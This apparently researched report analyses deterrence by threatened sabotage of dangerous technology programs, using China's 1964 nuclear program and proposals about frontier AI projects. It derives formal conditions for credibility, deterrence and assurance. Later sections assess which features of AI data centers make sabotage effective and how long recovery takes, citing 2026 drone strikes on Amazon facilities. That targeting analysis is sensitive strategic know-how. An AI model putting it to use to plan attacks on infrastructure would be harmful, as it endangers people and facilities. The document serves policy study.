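# Deterrence by Threatened Sabotage of Technology Programs: The Formal Conditions for Stability

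## The situation: a program, a line and a threat

In deterrence by threatened sabotage, one state tries to keep another from completing a dangerous technology by threatening to disrupt the work if it passes a certain point. The point that is supposed to trigger the sabotage is called the threshold, or red line. The technology may be a nuclear weapon or, in proposals made since 2025, an AI system far more capable than any rival's. The builder is the state whose program might cross the threshold, and the threatener is the state making the threat. Sabotage here means any deliberate disruption of a program, from covert tampering with equipment to a cyberattack or an air strike.

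The United States came close to the threatener's position in 1964. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), a secret estimate dated 26 August, concluded from aerial photographs that China had a nuclear test site at Lop Nor, in its far west, which could be ready in about two months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, had already advised that bombing China's nuclear facilities was feasible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, an account drawn from declassified papers. President Johnson's advisers met on 15 September and decided against an unprovoked American strike. They hoped for joint action with the Soviet Union, which might have included a warning to China not to test. When they raised the idea with the Soviet ambassador, he gave no direct reply. China exploded its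 first nuclear device on 16 October.

The United States had the means to attack, but China built the bomb anyway. A successful threat would have stopped China before it had the bomb, without any American aircraft taking off. The question is when a threat alone is enough to stop a program.

### Players, payoffs and the last move

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the question precise. The players here are the builder and the threatener. Each has a payoff for every way the game can end, a number that expresses how good or bad that ending is for that player. A strategy is a complete plan for every point at which the player might have to choose, including points that play never reaches. Those unreached points matter because a deterrent threat is a plan for a situation the threatener hopes never to face. An equilibrium is a set of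 strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

This example is a game with two moves. The builder decides whether to stop below the line or cross it. If it crosses, the threatener decides whether to attack the program or accept the result. The payoffs below are invented for illustration.

| How the game ends | Builder | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Builder stops | 0 | 0 |
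| Builder crosses, threatener accepts | 5 | −6 |
| Builder crosses, threatener attacks | −3 | −4 |

Backward induction solves such a game by starting from its last move. If the builder has crossed, the threatener loses 4 by attacking and 6 by accepting, so it attacks. The builder can predict this and stops, because stopping yields 0 and crossing would yield −3. The prospect of an attack therefore deters the builder, and no attack takes place.

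Now suppose the attack is worse for the threatener and leaves it at −8. Once the builder has crossed the line, the threatener would rather accept the crossing than attack. A builder who foresees this crosses and gets 5. The same warning no longer deters the builder, because a threat is credible only if the threatener would prefer to carry it out once the line is crossed.

In the second version, the pair of plans "stop" and "attack if the builder crosses" still meets the definition of an equilibrium. The builder would lose by crossing if the threatener followed its plan, and the threatener loses nothing by holding a plan that nobody tests. Backward induction rules the pair out because the threatener would not attack once the builder had crossed. Game theorists call an equilibrium "subgame perfect" if it survives this check at every possible decision point. This is the more useful standard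 for a threat of sabotage, since a builder with years to prepare has every reason to ask what the threatener would really do.

### Deterring an act and compelling its reversal

The two-move game begins with the builder below the line. Often, though, the builder is already past the point where the threatener would like it to be, which makes the threatener's task harder. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps an adversary from starting something, from what he called compellence, which makes an adversary do something. The two differ in timing and in who has to move first. A driver who parks across a road deters other drivers from using it, because they would have to choose to collide. A driver who wants the parked car gone must approach so fast that only the parked driver can prevent the crash.

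A deterrent threat can remain in place indefinitely, and ideally is never carried out. A compellent threat needs a deadline, because without one the adversary can keep putting off compliance. A demand to stop is also clearer than a demand to go back, which must specify how far. For a weapons program, "do not enrich uranium above this level" is a deterrent demand and "dismantle the enrichment plant" is a compellent one. The same aircraft can be used to threaten the adversary in both cases, but the second demand needs a date, an extent and some reason to believe that another demand will not follow.

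Technology programs keep advancing, so a threatener that draws its line late, or learns late that the builder has crossed it, may intend to deter but have to compel instead. In September 1964, demanding that China not test a nuclear device would still have been deterrence, but demanding that it stop enriching uranium would have been compellence. A plant at Lanzhou was already producing the material for the first device, as Burr (2014) recounts in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, but American intelligence did not know it.

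Schelling also insisted that every coercive threat needs a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other side believes that stopping will prevent the shot. In the game above, the builder's payoff of 0 for stopping depends on that belief. If the builder expects an attack whether or not it stops, stopping might also yield −3, while crossing offers some chance of 5.

### Prevention and preemption

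A preventive attack is meant to stop a shift of power that is still some way off, while a preemptive attack is launched in the belief that the other side is about to act first. Writers often confuse the two terms, and the literature on 1964 uses both for the same American plans, which were preventive by these definitions. The officials who met that September were worried about what China might do over the following years, not responding to an expected Chinese attack. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, called the implications over a 15-year period "horrendous".

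A state has more time to decide on a preventive attack than on a preemptive one. If it is considering prevention, it can usually wait another month, gather more intelligence and try diplomacy, though the program may become harder to destroy in the meantime. A state considering preemption believes that if it waits, the other side will strike first. Threatened sabotage of a program is basically preventive, but it can become preemptive when two states are both building and each fears that the other is about to strike its project.

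### How the threat differs from nuclear retaliation

The best-known form of deterrence works by retaliation. Under mutual assured destruction, each nuclear power keeps enough weapons safe from a first strike to devastate the attacker afterwards, and so neither attacks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most intellectual work), states this logic as a formula. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the adversary's arsenal before it can answer, D the damage suffered if the strike fails, and I a cost paid either way. If waiting is worth roughly nothing, striking first pays only when the prize exceeds

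V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If I is 5 and D is 100, the required prize is 110 when the chance of success, π, is one in two, and 950 when it is one in ten. The required prize grows without limit as π approaches zero, which is why secure retaliatory forces preserve the peace in the model.

A threat of sabotage instead targets the project itself, and the threatener must carry it out before the capability exists. The reason is starkest in the 2025 paper's model, where a state that first attains general AI and keeps it under control dominates the other in every domain, leaving the loser no second strike to threaten. If the leader loses control of its system, both states are ruined. The assumption of total domination does not hold for every technology, and it plainly did not hold for China's nuclear program in 1964. According to one American memo of the time, China could eventually do "significant,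 but not crippling" damage to US forces in Asia, while the United States would be able to destroy China. Washington could still rely on ordinary retaliation after a Chinese test, which made the test bearable and weakened the case for attacking.

A successful act of sabotage also removes or at least postpones the danger, whereas retaliation avenges a disaster that has already happened. This changes which half of Schelling's bargain is hard to believe. In nuclear deterrence it is the threat, because a state that has just suffered a nuclear attack may gain nothing by destroying the attacker's cities, and strategists have long struggled to explain why it would do so. Its promise to hold fire if nobody attacks is easy to believe, because retaliation without an attack would serve no purpose. With sabotage, the promise is the harder half to believe. A state that threatens to sabotage a program has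 an obvious motive to strike when the builder crosses the line, but it has much the same motive beforehand, because a builder that stops just below the line is still dangerous and wrecking its facilities would make it less so.

Work on a weapon is also harder to detect than a nuclear attack, which is usually obvious. The work is done in secret, so a threatener has to discover it before punishing or preventing anything.

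### Why the question has returned

AI has made these old problems current again. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, a regime in which rivals would meet any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the idea some months later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, where they wrote of states that would "preemptively sabotage" projects they saw as imminent threats. The word "preemptively" fits only if finishing the project counts as striking first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at RAND, the American policy institute, rejects MAIM's basic threat as not credible. Another RAND author, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the United States and China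 as players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each does better by acting against the other although both would gain from cooperating. In Root's equilibrium, each sabotages the other, whereas MAIM's proponents want a threat strong enough that nobody has to act on it.

### What the threat requires

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, tested MAIM against a general checklist of seven requirements in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The builder must be unable to reach the forbidden result without crossing the line, and the threatener must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The threatener's capability and will must both be credible. The threatened cost must exceed what the builder stands to gain, and the builder must respond to costs and benefits, though it need not be perfectly rational.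 This last requirement is close to a premise of game theory. The others reduce to four conditions: the effect of sabotage on the builder, its cost to the threatener, a usable line, and observation. The checklist omits a fifth condition, assurance, which Schelling considers part of any threat. The American deliberations of 1964 had problems with all five.

The question of how much an attack would achieve came up early. A policy memo estimated that direct action would put China's facilities out of operation for "perhaps four or five" years at best. A State Department study of April 1964 added that a strike could miss important installations and that China would go on building. Even so, the threat of a delay that long might deter a builder if the attack also did enough other harm.

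The same study, by Robert Johnson of the department's Policy Planning Council, found that a Chinese bomb did not matter enough to justify great political damage or high military risks. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson 2001) describes a September paper in which Johnson returned to the lasting political damage a strike would do. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote that he and his colleagues would rather see a Chinese test than start a military strike at that time. In the terms of the game, they preferred accepting to attacking, so a threat to attack would have been empty if China could read it correctly.

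The line under discussion was a nuclear test. Tests are easy to detect and easy to describe in a warning, but a state that tests a bomb has already built one. A line at the production of bomb material would have left more time, but production was hard to observe. The CIA expected no test until after the end of 1964, because the only production reactor its analysts had found, at Baotou, could not have made enough plutonium before mid-1965. On 15 October the agency revised its forecast to a test within six to eight months. The test took place the next day, and the device used highly enriched uranium instead of plutonium.

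In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) similarly argue that an AI standoff based on threatened sabotage stays stable only while rivals can see into each other's projects and disrupt them. Security would have to keep the technology from terrorists and other non-state groups without shutting out a rival government. They think both visibility and the potential for sabotage are probably high while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

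Assurance would have been the hardest condition to meet in 1964. China's leaders wanted the bomb because of their confrontations with the United States in the 1950s, above all the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1955. "If we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing," Mao told the Politburo in April 1956 (quoted in Burr). Along with a threat to bomb the program, the United States would have had to promise that a China without nuclear weapons had nothing to fear.

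## A simple game and the three inequalities it yields

A threat to sabotage a program and a promise to spare it depend on some of the same quantities, especially what the attacker would lose by attacking and how well the attack would work. Slightly extending the two-move game makes this relationship precise. In the extended game, the threatener can attack whether the builder has stopped or crossed, and the payoffs depend on seven quantities. The last column of the table gives invented values for illustration.

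| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | What the builder gains from the finished capability | 100 |
| L | What the threatener loses if the builder has it | 80 |
| c | What the builder spends, irrecoverably, by crossing the line | 15 |
| p | Probability that an attack stops the program | 0.7 |
| d | Extra harm that an attack does to the builder | 20 |
| k | What an attack costs the threatener | 30 |
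| r | Probability that a builder that has stopped will later cross unseen | 0.3 |

The builder moves first and either stops below the line or crosses it. The threatener sees the builder's choice without error, then either attacks once or holds back. If it attacks, the threatener loses k whatever the result, and the builder loses d even if its program survives. V, c and d are in the builder's units and L and k are in the threatener's, but we never need to compare the two.

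This section again uses backward induction and tests whether a threat is credible by subgame perfection. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced that test in 1965 to eliminate equilibria that made no economic sense, according to Econlib. In a book on nuclear deterrence, Powell (1990) used game theory to study how states try to make threats of force credible when any use of force might escalate to mutual devastation. The game here is far simpler than the situation Powell studied, because an attack on a program has a fixed cost and ends the game.

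### Working back from the attack

Suppose the builder has crossed. If the threatener holds back, it loses L. If it attacks, it pays k and still loses L in the cases where the attack fails, so its expected payoff is −k − (1 − p)L. Attacking is the better choice when this exceeds −L, which simplifies to the credibility condition:

pL > k.

For the threatener to attack, the loss it expects to avert, pL, has to be greater than the cost of attacking, k. In the example, pL is 0.7 × 80 = 56 and k is 30, so the threatener would attack. In 1964 Bundy and his colleagues in effect judged that pL was smaller than k.

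This condition does not include d, the harm to the builder. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued against the idea that a threat is plausible only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the threatener. Its plausibility depends on whether the threatener would act, and to decide that, the threatener need only compare its own two outcomes. Unlike this report, Schelling reserved the word "threat" for a declaration that one will do something one would rather not do when the time comes, and suggested "warning" for cases where one would have every reason to act. By that usage, a threatener whose pL exceeds k is only giving a warning.

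A builder that expects an attack will compare stopping, which yields 0, with crossing. If it crosses, it keeps V with probability 1 − p, suffers d and has spent c. The prospect of attack therefore deters it when

(1 − p)V − d − c < 0.

In the example, this deterrence condition gives 30 − 20 − 15 = −5, so the builder stops. The margin is thin, because with the other values unchanged, the builder would cross if the attack had less than a 65% chance of success. A threatener with a less reliable attack can compensate by doing more harm, since a larger d and a larger p both lower the sum.

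The cost c affects the builder's decision only until the builder has spent it. Suppose the threatener makes its threat after the builder has spent the 15. Stopping now leaves the builder at −15, while continuing leaves it at −5. A threat that would have deterred the builder a year earlier no longer works, although neither the aircraft nor the target has changed. Sunk costs therefore give the threatener another reason to make its threat early, besides the difficulty of compelling a reversal.

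In MIRI's checklist, capability corresponds to p, will to the credibility condition, and the size of the threatened cost to the deterrence condition.

### Sparing a builder that has stopped

So far the builder has been assured a payoff of 0 if it stops. Whether that holds depends on r, the threatener's estimate of the chance that the builder will later cross unnoticed. Only an unnoticed crossing matters here, because the threatener could respond to a visible one when it happened. Inspections, secrecy and past conduct can all change r.

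If the threatener leaves the stopped builder alone, its expected loss is rL. If it attacks, it pays k and removes the danger with probability p, so that its expected loss is k + (1 − p)rL. It will hold back, or at least have no reason not to, when

prL ≤ k.

This is the assurance condition. In the example an attack on a stopped builder would avert an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 × 80 = 16.8 at a cost of 30, so the builder is safe. Putting it together with the credibility condition gives a range for the cost of attacking:

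prL ≤ k < pL.

The cost of an attack must be high enough that the threatener won't attack a builder that stops, but low enough that it will attack one that crosses. Here the cost must be at least 16.8 and less than 56. This range narrows as r rises and vanishes when r reaches 1, because the threatener then sees no difference between a builder that has stopped and one that has not.

The same two conditions require the technology to be dangerous enough to make the threat credible, but not so dangerous that the threatener attacks a builder that has stopped. With k at 30, L must be between about 43 and 143. If L is lower, the threatener would rather accept the finished capability than carry out the threat. A 30% chance of a secret crossing is reason enough to attack a builder that has stopped if L is higher.

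A more effective attack (a higher p) strengthens credibility and deterrence but weakens assurance. The weaker assurance never matters in this example, because even an attack certain to succeed would avert a loss of only 24 by hitting a stopped builder, which is less than the attack's cost. With a larger r, it could matter a great deal.

### Changing one number at a time

Each of the four endings now has a payoff for both states.

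| How the game ends | Builder | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Builder stops, threatener holds back | 0 | −rL = −24 |
| Builder stops, threatener attacks | −d = −20 | −k − (1 − p)rL = −37.2 |
| Builder crosses, threatener holds back | V − c = 85 | −L = −80 |
| Builder crosses, threatener attacks | (1 − p)V − d − c = −5 | −k − (1 − p)L = −54 |

The threatener attacks if the builder crosses (−54 is better than −80) and holds back if the builder stops (−24 is better than −37.2). The builder therefore gets −5 from crossing and 0 from stopping, so it stops. A small change to a single number can reverse this outcome.

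| Change | Credibility | Builder's payoff if it crosses and the threatener attacks | Assurance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 > 30 | −5 | 16.8 < 30 | Builder stops, no attack |
| p = 0.6 | 48 > 30 | 5 | 14.4 < 30 | Builder crosses, threatener attacks |
| r = 0.6 | 56 > 30 | −5 | 33.6 > 30 | Threatener attacks either way |
| k = 15 | 56 > 15 | −5 | 16.8 > 15 | Threatener attacks either way |
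| k = 60 | 56 < 60 | −5 | 16.8 < 60 | Builder crosses, threatener accepts |

When p falls to 0.6, the threat is still credible and the builder knows it, but the builder crosses anyway because a 40% chance of keeping a prize worth 100 outweighs the harm and the expense. The threatener then attacks and ends up with a payoff of −62. Neither state has bluffed or misread the other, so clearer communication would not have prevented the attack. To deter the builder, the threatener would have needed an attack that was more likely to succeed or one that did more harm, with d above 25.

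When r rises to 0.6, stopping no longer protects the builder, because the threatener loses 30 by attacking a compliant builder but averts an expected loss of 33.6. The builder gets −20 if it stops and −5 if it crosses, so it crosses and the threatener attacks. The same threat would have deterred the builder if it had believed that stopping was safe.

In this case, the builder suffers the damage d whether it stops or crosses, so the size of d no longer affects its choice. Crossing is better whenever (1 − p)V exceeds c. Schelling noted that an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway also has reason to do the forbidden thing sooner.

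Even so, some builders would stop. If p were 0.9 and r 0.6, the chance of getting through an attack would be worth 10 to the builder, less than the 15 it would have to spend. The builder would stay below the line, where the threatener would attack it.

### When cheaper sabotage backfires

Halving the cost of an attack, to k = 15, leaves both players worse off. The credibility condition holds by a wider margin than before, and the builder's payoff from crossing under attack is still −5. But attacking a stopped builder now averts a loss of 16.8 at a cost of 15, so the threatener would no longer keep its promise to leave that builder alone. The builder therefore crosses and the threatener attacks. The threatener's payoff is −39, compared with −24 at the original cost, where it attacks nobody. The builder's payoff is −5 instead of 0.

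The less downside an attack has for the threatener, the more credible the threat thus becomes, but the less credible the promise of safety. A cyberattack that nobody can trace might have very little downside for its maker. A builder would readily believe that the threatener would use such a weapon, and would doubt a promise not to. Schelling raised a related worry about nuclear forces in 1960, that too great a capacity for surprise attack may drive an enemy to strike first for fear of being disarmed.

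The threatener can solve this problem if it can commit itself not to attack a compliant builder. Schelling treated a commitment as a penalty that a player visibly and irreversibly attaches to every course of action but one, and he noted that a finite penalty works if it is large enough. In the game with k at 15, the threatener gains 16.8 − 15 = 1.8 by attacking a compliant builder. Any penalty above 1.8 for such an attack, perhaps the loss of an ally's support, would make the promise believable. The builder would then stop, and the threatener would gain 15 by giving up an option it would otherwise have used.

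Penalties can also make an empty threat credible. With k at 60, the threatener prefers accepting a crossing to attacking by a margin of 4, so its threat is credible only if failing to attack carries a penalty of more than 4. A president who has staked enough domestic reputation on a red line may face such a penalty. But the builder might cross by mistake, and the threatener would then have to launch an attack it would rather have avoided.

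A threatener may need both kinds of commitment at once, as in one of Schelling's examples, adapted here to sabotage. If the builder crosses and the threatener holds back, the builder gets 5 and the threatener 2. If the builder crosses and the threatener attacks, each gets 1. If the builder stops and the threatener holds back, each gets 4. If the builder stops and the threatener attacks, the builder gets 0 and the threatener 5.

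Without any commitment, this threatener would spare a builder that crossed and attack one that stopped, the opposite of what deterrence requires. Committing itself only to attack a builder that crosses would not help, because the builder would be attacked either way and would cross to get 1 instead of 0. The threatener must also commit itself to spare a builder that stops. The builder then gets 4 by stopping and 1 by crossing, so it stops. This second commitment means giving up the threatener's chance of getting 5.

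### What the game leaves out

Perfect observation is the game's largest simplification. Real intelligence is noisy, so a threatener may attack on a false alarm or miss a real crossing. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models how states respond when a rival invests in arms. In the model, the threat of preventive war deters a perfectly transparent investment, so peace prevails. If a state can hide the investment, it may try to present its rival with a finished capability, and the rival may strike without conclusive evidence.

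Both states in the game also know all seven numbers. Schelling thought this was often an extraordinary assumption, since a state may be unable to reveal its true preferences even when it badly wants to. He compared it to a prisoner under torture who does not know the secret his captors want and cannot convince them of that. Likewise, a builder that has stopped for good may know that r is close to zero but be unable to show it. The threatener, by contrast, may want to hide its true number, because a state whose attack would cost it 60 has a strong incentive to pretend that the cost is 30. The political scientist Slantchev notes that demands in a crisis generally carry little weight unless a show of force backs them.

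The assumption that the threatener attacks only once can decide whether deterrence holds. Suppose p is 0.6 and the builder crosses. If the threatener could strike again whenever the program survived, and the second attack worked as well as the first, the builder's chance of keeping its prize would fall from 40% to 16%. Its expected harm would rise from 20 to 28, and the value of crossing would fall from 5 to −27, so deterrence would hold again. But a builder that has survived one attack may bury or disperse what is left, which would make the second attack less effective. Barnett and Scher leave open, among other questions, whether repeated sabotage of AI projects is viable.

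The game assumes that nothing changes while the threatener waits. In practice, a program may become harder to destroy each month, which gives the threatener a reason to strike early that none of the three inequalities captures. The game also assumes that the builder gains nothing by stopping now in order to cross in secret later. A builder with that plan would value stopping at more than 0, so it would be easier to deter, but its stopping would be worth less to the threatener. Finally, the game treats each state as a single actor that calculates correctly. Schelling accepted that a theory built on rational behavior might turn out to be a good approximation of reality or a caricature of it.

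Finally, the simple game has only one state building anything. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models an AI race in which both states build, and both suffer if the state that gets there first loses control of its system. The cost of that disaster lowers the payoffs for leading and following equally, so it cancels, just as d does when an attack comes either way. If deploying costs 5, the chance of keeping control is one in two and the loser gets no share of the prize, a state prefers to go first once the prize is worth more than 10, whether the disaster would cost 100 or a million. Each state in such a race is building and could also threaten its rival, and the payoff from stopping is no longer fixed at 0 but depends on whether the rival succeeds or fails.

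## What sabotage does to the builder: denial and punishment

An attack on a program can keep the technology out of the builder's hands, and it can also damage other things the builder values. The political scientist Glenn Snyder built a theory on this difference in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure. In Cold War Europe, an army able to halt a Soviet invasion was a means of denial, and the threat of nuclear strikes on Soviet cities was a means of punishment. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* applies this distinction to the alliance's strategy. In the sabotage game, denial depends on p, the probability that an attack stops the program, and punishment depends on d, the extra harm.

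Threatened sabotage is mainly denial, because it targets the project itself. A covert cyberattack, such as the Stuxnet worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, may do almost no other harm, so nearly all of its deterrent effect depends on p. Sabotage becomes punishment when the threatener also aims at things outside the program, such as ports or unrelated industries, or when the attack is likely to start a wider war. An air strike usually combines denial and punishment.

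Punishment can substitute for denial, but the amount needed depends on the size of the prize. In the earlier example, where the prize is worth 100, the extra harm has to exceed 15 to deter the builder. If the prize is worth 500, the harm has to exceed 135, or the attack has to be more than 97% certain to work. A builder that expects the technology to bring it lasting dominance will therefore accept heavy punishment for a modest chance of success.

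### Delay instead of success

Sabotage seldom ends a program for good. The American memo of 1964 that hoped to put China's facilities out of operation for four or five years was describing a delay, and a builder that has only lost time can try again. Suppose that an attack that works, which it does with probability p, sets the builder back T months. Rebuilding costs b a month. When the builder gets back to where it was, the threatener attacks again, with the same p and d as before, and if that attack fails the builder finishes and gets V. One more attempt is then worth

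X = (1 − p)V − d − bT,

and trying again pays as long as X is positive, which means as long as

T < [(1 − p)V − d] / b.

With the earlier values and a rebuilding cost of 0.5 a month, the limit is (30 − 20) / 0.5 = 20 months. A builder that loses less than 20 months will rebuild.

Another setback returns the builder to the same position, so if one more attempt is worth making, the one after that is too. Let W be the value of never giving up. The builder gets X from the next attempt and, with probability p, faces the same choice again, so W = X + pW, or W = X / (1 − p). Crossing the line was worth −5 when a successful attack ended the program, so the builder stopped short of it. If an attack only delays the program, the value of crossing becomes −5 + pW.

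| Delay per successful attack | One more attempt | Best plan after a setback | Crossing in the first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 | Keep trying, worth 23.3 | 11.3 |
| 12 months | 4 | Keep trying, worth 13.3 | 4.3 |
| 18 months | 1 | Keep trying, worth 3.3 | −2.7 |
| 24 months | −2 | Give up, worth 0 | −5 |

An attack that delays the builder by a year no longer deters it, even though the attack still has a 70% chance of working. To deter the builder in this example, the delay must be about 16 months. If the delay is between 16 and 20 months, the builder would not start, but if it had already started, it would keep rebuilding after every attack.

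The threatener also gets less for what it spends. Against a builder that never gives up, attacks that set the program back a year at a time would delay it by 28 months on average. The threatener would have to launch an average of 3.3 attacks, at a total cost of 100. In its own calculation, it must replace L, the loss it averts, with the value of postponing L.

All this assumes that the prize keeps its value while the builder rebuilds. If the prize instead loses 1% of its value each month, perhaps because a rival is getting ahead, then after a year's delay the builder would expect to gain 26.6 from another attempt and lose 26 to rebuilding and harm, so it would narrowly choose to try again. After another year's delay, the expected prize would be 23.6 and the builder would give up. Foreseeing this, it would not cross the line in the first place, since crossing is now worth about −4.6. Delay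 therefore deters best when a rival is advancing without delay. If two states keep delaying each other by similar amounts, the prize keeps its value for both, and both still have a reason to rebuild.

### How long an AI project would take to recover

The most advanced AI projects depend on a few enormous buildings. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the New Carlisle site of Amazon and the AI company Anthropic first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene about 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's use of computing, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

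Buildings this size are hard to hide, partly because of their cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of capacity. That is a reasonable first guess at T for a builder that loses its only large site and has to start from bare ground. If rivals kept up the present pace, the capacity of the largest site would more than triple in a year while the builder stood still.

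What matters for delay, though, is how much of the builder's usable computing an attack removes, and the builder can influence that.

| Feature of the project | Effect on p | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Computing concentrated at one site | Raises it, since one attack can stop the work | 1 to 3.6 years for a gigawatt site, less with spare computing elsewhere |
| Dependence on power and cooling | Raises it, since a site can stop while its chips survive | Shorter than rebuilding if the structure is sound and replacements are at hand |
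| Dependence on new chips | Little effect on an attack against a working site | Lengthens recovery from any attack that destroys chips |
| Copied model weights | Lowers it for the loss of a trained model, but not for the loss of computing | Very short if a sound copy survives |
| Training spread over several sites | Lowers it if one attack cannot reach them all | Work continues more slowly |
| Burial and hardening | Lowers it for air strikes, but not for cyberattacks | Possibly longer if an attack gets through |

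When an attack destroys the builder's chips, the speed of recovery depends on how quickly the builder can replace them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives lead times of about half a year for buying large numbers of AI chips and about two years for a significant upgrade of a chip factory. Those figures assume peacetime and willing sellers. A threatener that also controlled the supply of chips could make T much longer than the time needed to construct a building.

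Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a builder can copy them like any other file. A builder with a copy elsewhere would not have to repeat the training after losing a site, though it would still need computing power to train the next model. Copies also give thieves more places to steal the weights from, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think a competitor able to steal a leader's weights could keep catching up. If a saboteur has corrupted the model unnoticed, copies of it will be corrupt too.

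Spreading the training over several sites can greatly shorten the delay from an attack. Take a project with a year of work left and five equal sites. If an attack destroys one of them, the other four finish in 15 months, a delay of three months. Losing a single large site could delay the project by years. Spreading out the training also makes it less efficient, because the sites have to exchange data as they train. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect this loss of efficiency to shrink. They argue that better algorithms, better chips and progress in distributed training will at some point make big data centers unnecessary for going beyond today's frontier, so sabotage could slow AI development for a while but not halt it permanently. If they are right, a given attack will cause a shorter delay each year, and rebuilding will become more attractive.

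### The attacks on Amazon's data centers in 2026

War has now provided some evidence. After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, Iran fired drones and missiles at Gulf states that host American forces. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported on 3 March that Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services, had confirmed the damage. Drones had directly struck two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there. The Stack, a technology news site, said this was apparently the first physical attack on a giant cloud company's data center.

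A second Iranian strike affected Bahrain a few weeks later, and another in early April put several zones out of action, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that in mid-September the company said it could not restore the data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, and that its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

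The buildings had been out of use for six months and were still out of use, while customers who had copies and somewhere else to go lost much less. A builder with a single training site would face a similarly long outage.

Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, separate data centers that can take over from one another. This arrangement protects against a fire or a power cut, but not against an enemy with enough drones to hit every site in the region. It failed when the Iranian strikes damaged several sites at the same time, as *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains.

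Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, which makes these attacks closer to punishment than to denial. They were not an attempt to stop an AI program at a red line. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, thinks the attacks were also meant to create hesitation about the Emirates' plans for AI, and judges that they failed to do so. State-backed firms in the Emirates kept building a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi even after repeated attacks on data centers in the region, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*.

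Iran did affect the design of Stargate UAE. In April its armed forces released a video naming the first phase of the campus as a possible target. By September the Emirates were likely to split the rest of the project among several locations, according to Reuters' sources in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Officials were also considering underground halls, sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, blast-resistant concrete, air defenses, and backup power and cooling. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned. Such protection costs more, as Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* notes, but each measure would lower p or T in a future attack.

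### When only missiles are left

Protecting a project against covert sabotage but not against missiles may create a new danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that future AI projects become very hard to sabotage covertly. Developers could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix software flaws, and tighter security and surveillance could keep out human saboteurs. A rival that wanted to uphold its threat would then have only missiles, a situation they call dangerously unstable. The rival might wrongly conclude that a data center was training the most advanced system yet, fire on it and risk a nuclear war.

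According to the same paper, this would happen even with imperfect cyber defenses if some of the rivals lacked the skill for a cyberattack or if cyberattacks could not do enough damage. Even in wars between states with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have had a very large effect.

In the game, replacing a cyberattack with a missile strike raises both k and d, and neither change makes an attack more likely. The argument is much stronger as a point about the consequences of mistakes. If a threatener misreads the evidence, both governments may be able to keep damage to some software quiet, but a missile strike would be an unjustified attack on a nuclear power.

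### The builder's own deterrence

A builder can itself use denial and punishment to deter an attack on its project. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), RAND political scientist Karl Mueller groups the builder's options as "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond", and "reassure and reward", which correspond to denial, punishment and positive inducement. The threatener attacks only if pL exceeds k, and each group of options changes a different term. In the example, where p is 0.7, L is 80 and k is 30, the builder can remove the reason to attack by protecting its project until p falls to 0.375, threatening enough retaliation to raise k to 56, or reassuring the threatener until L falls to about 43.

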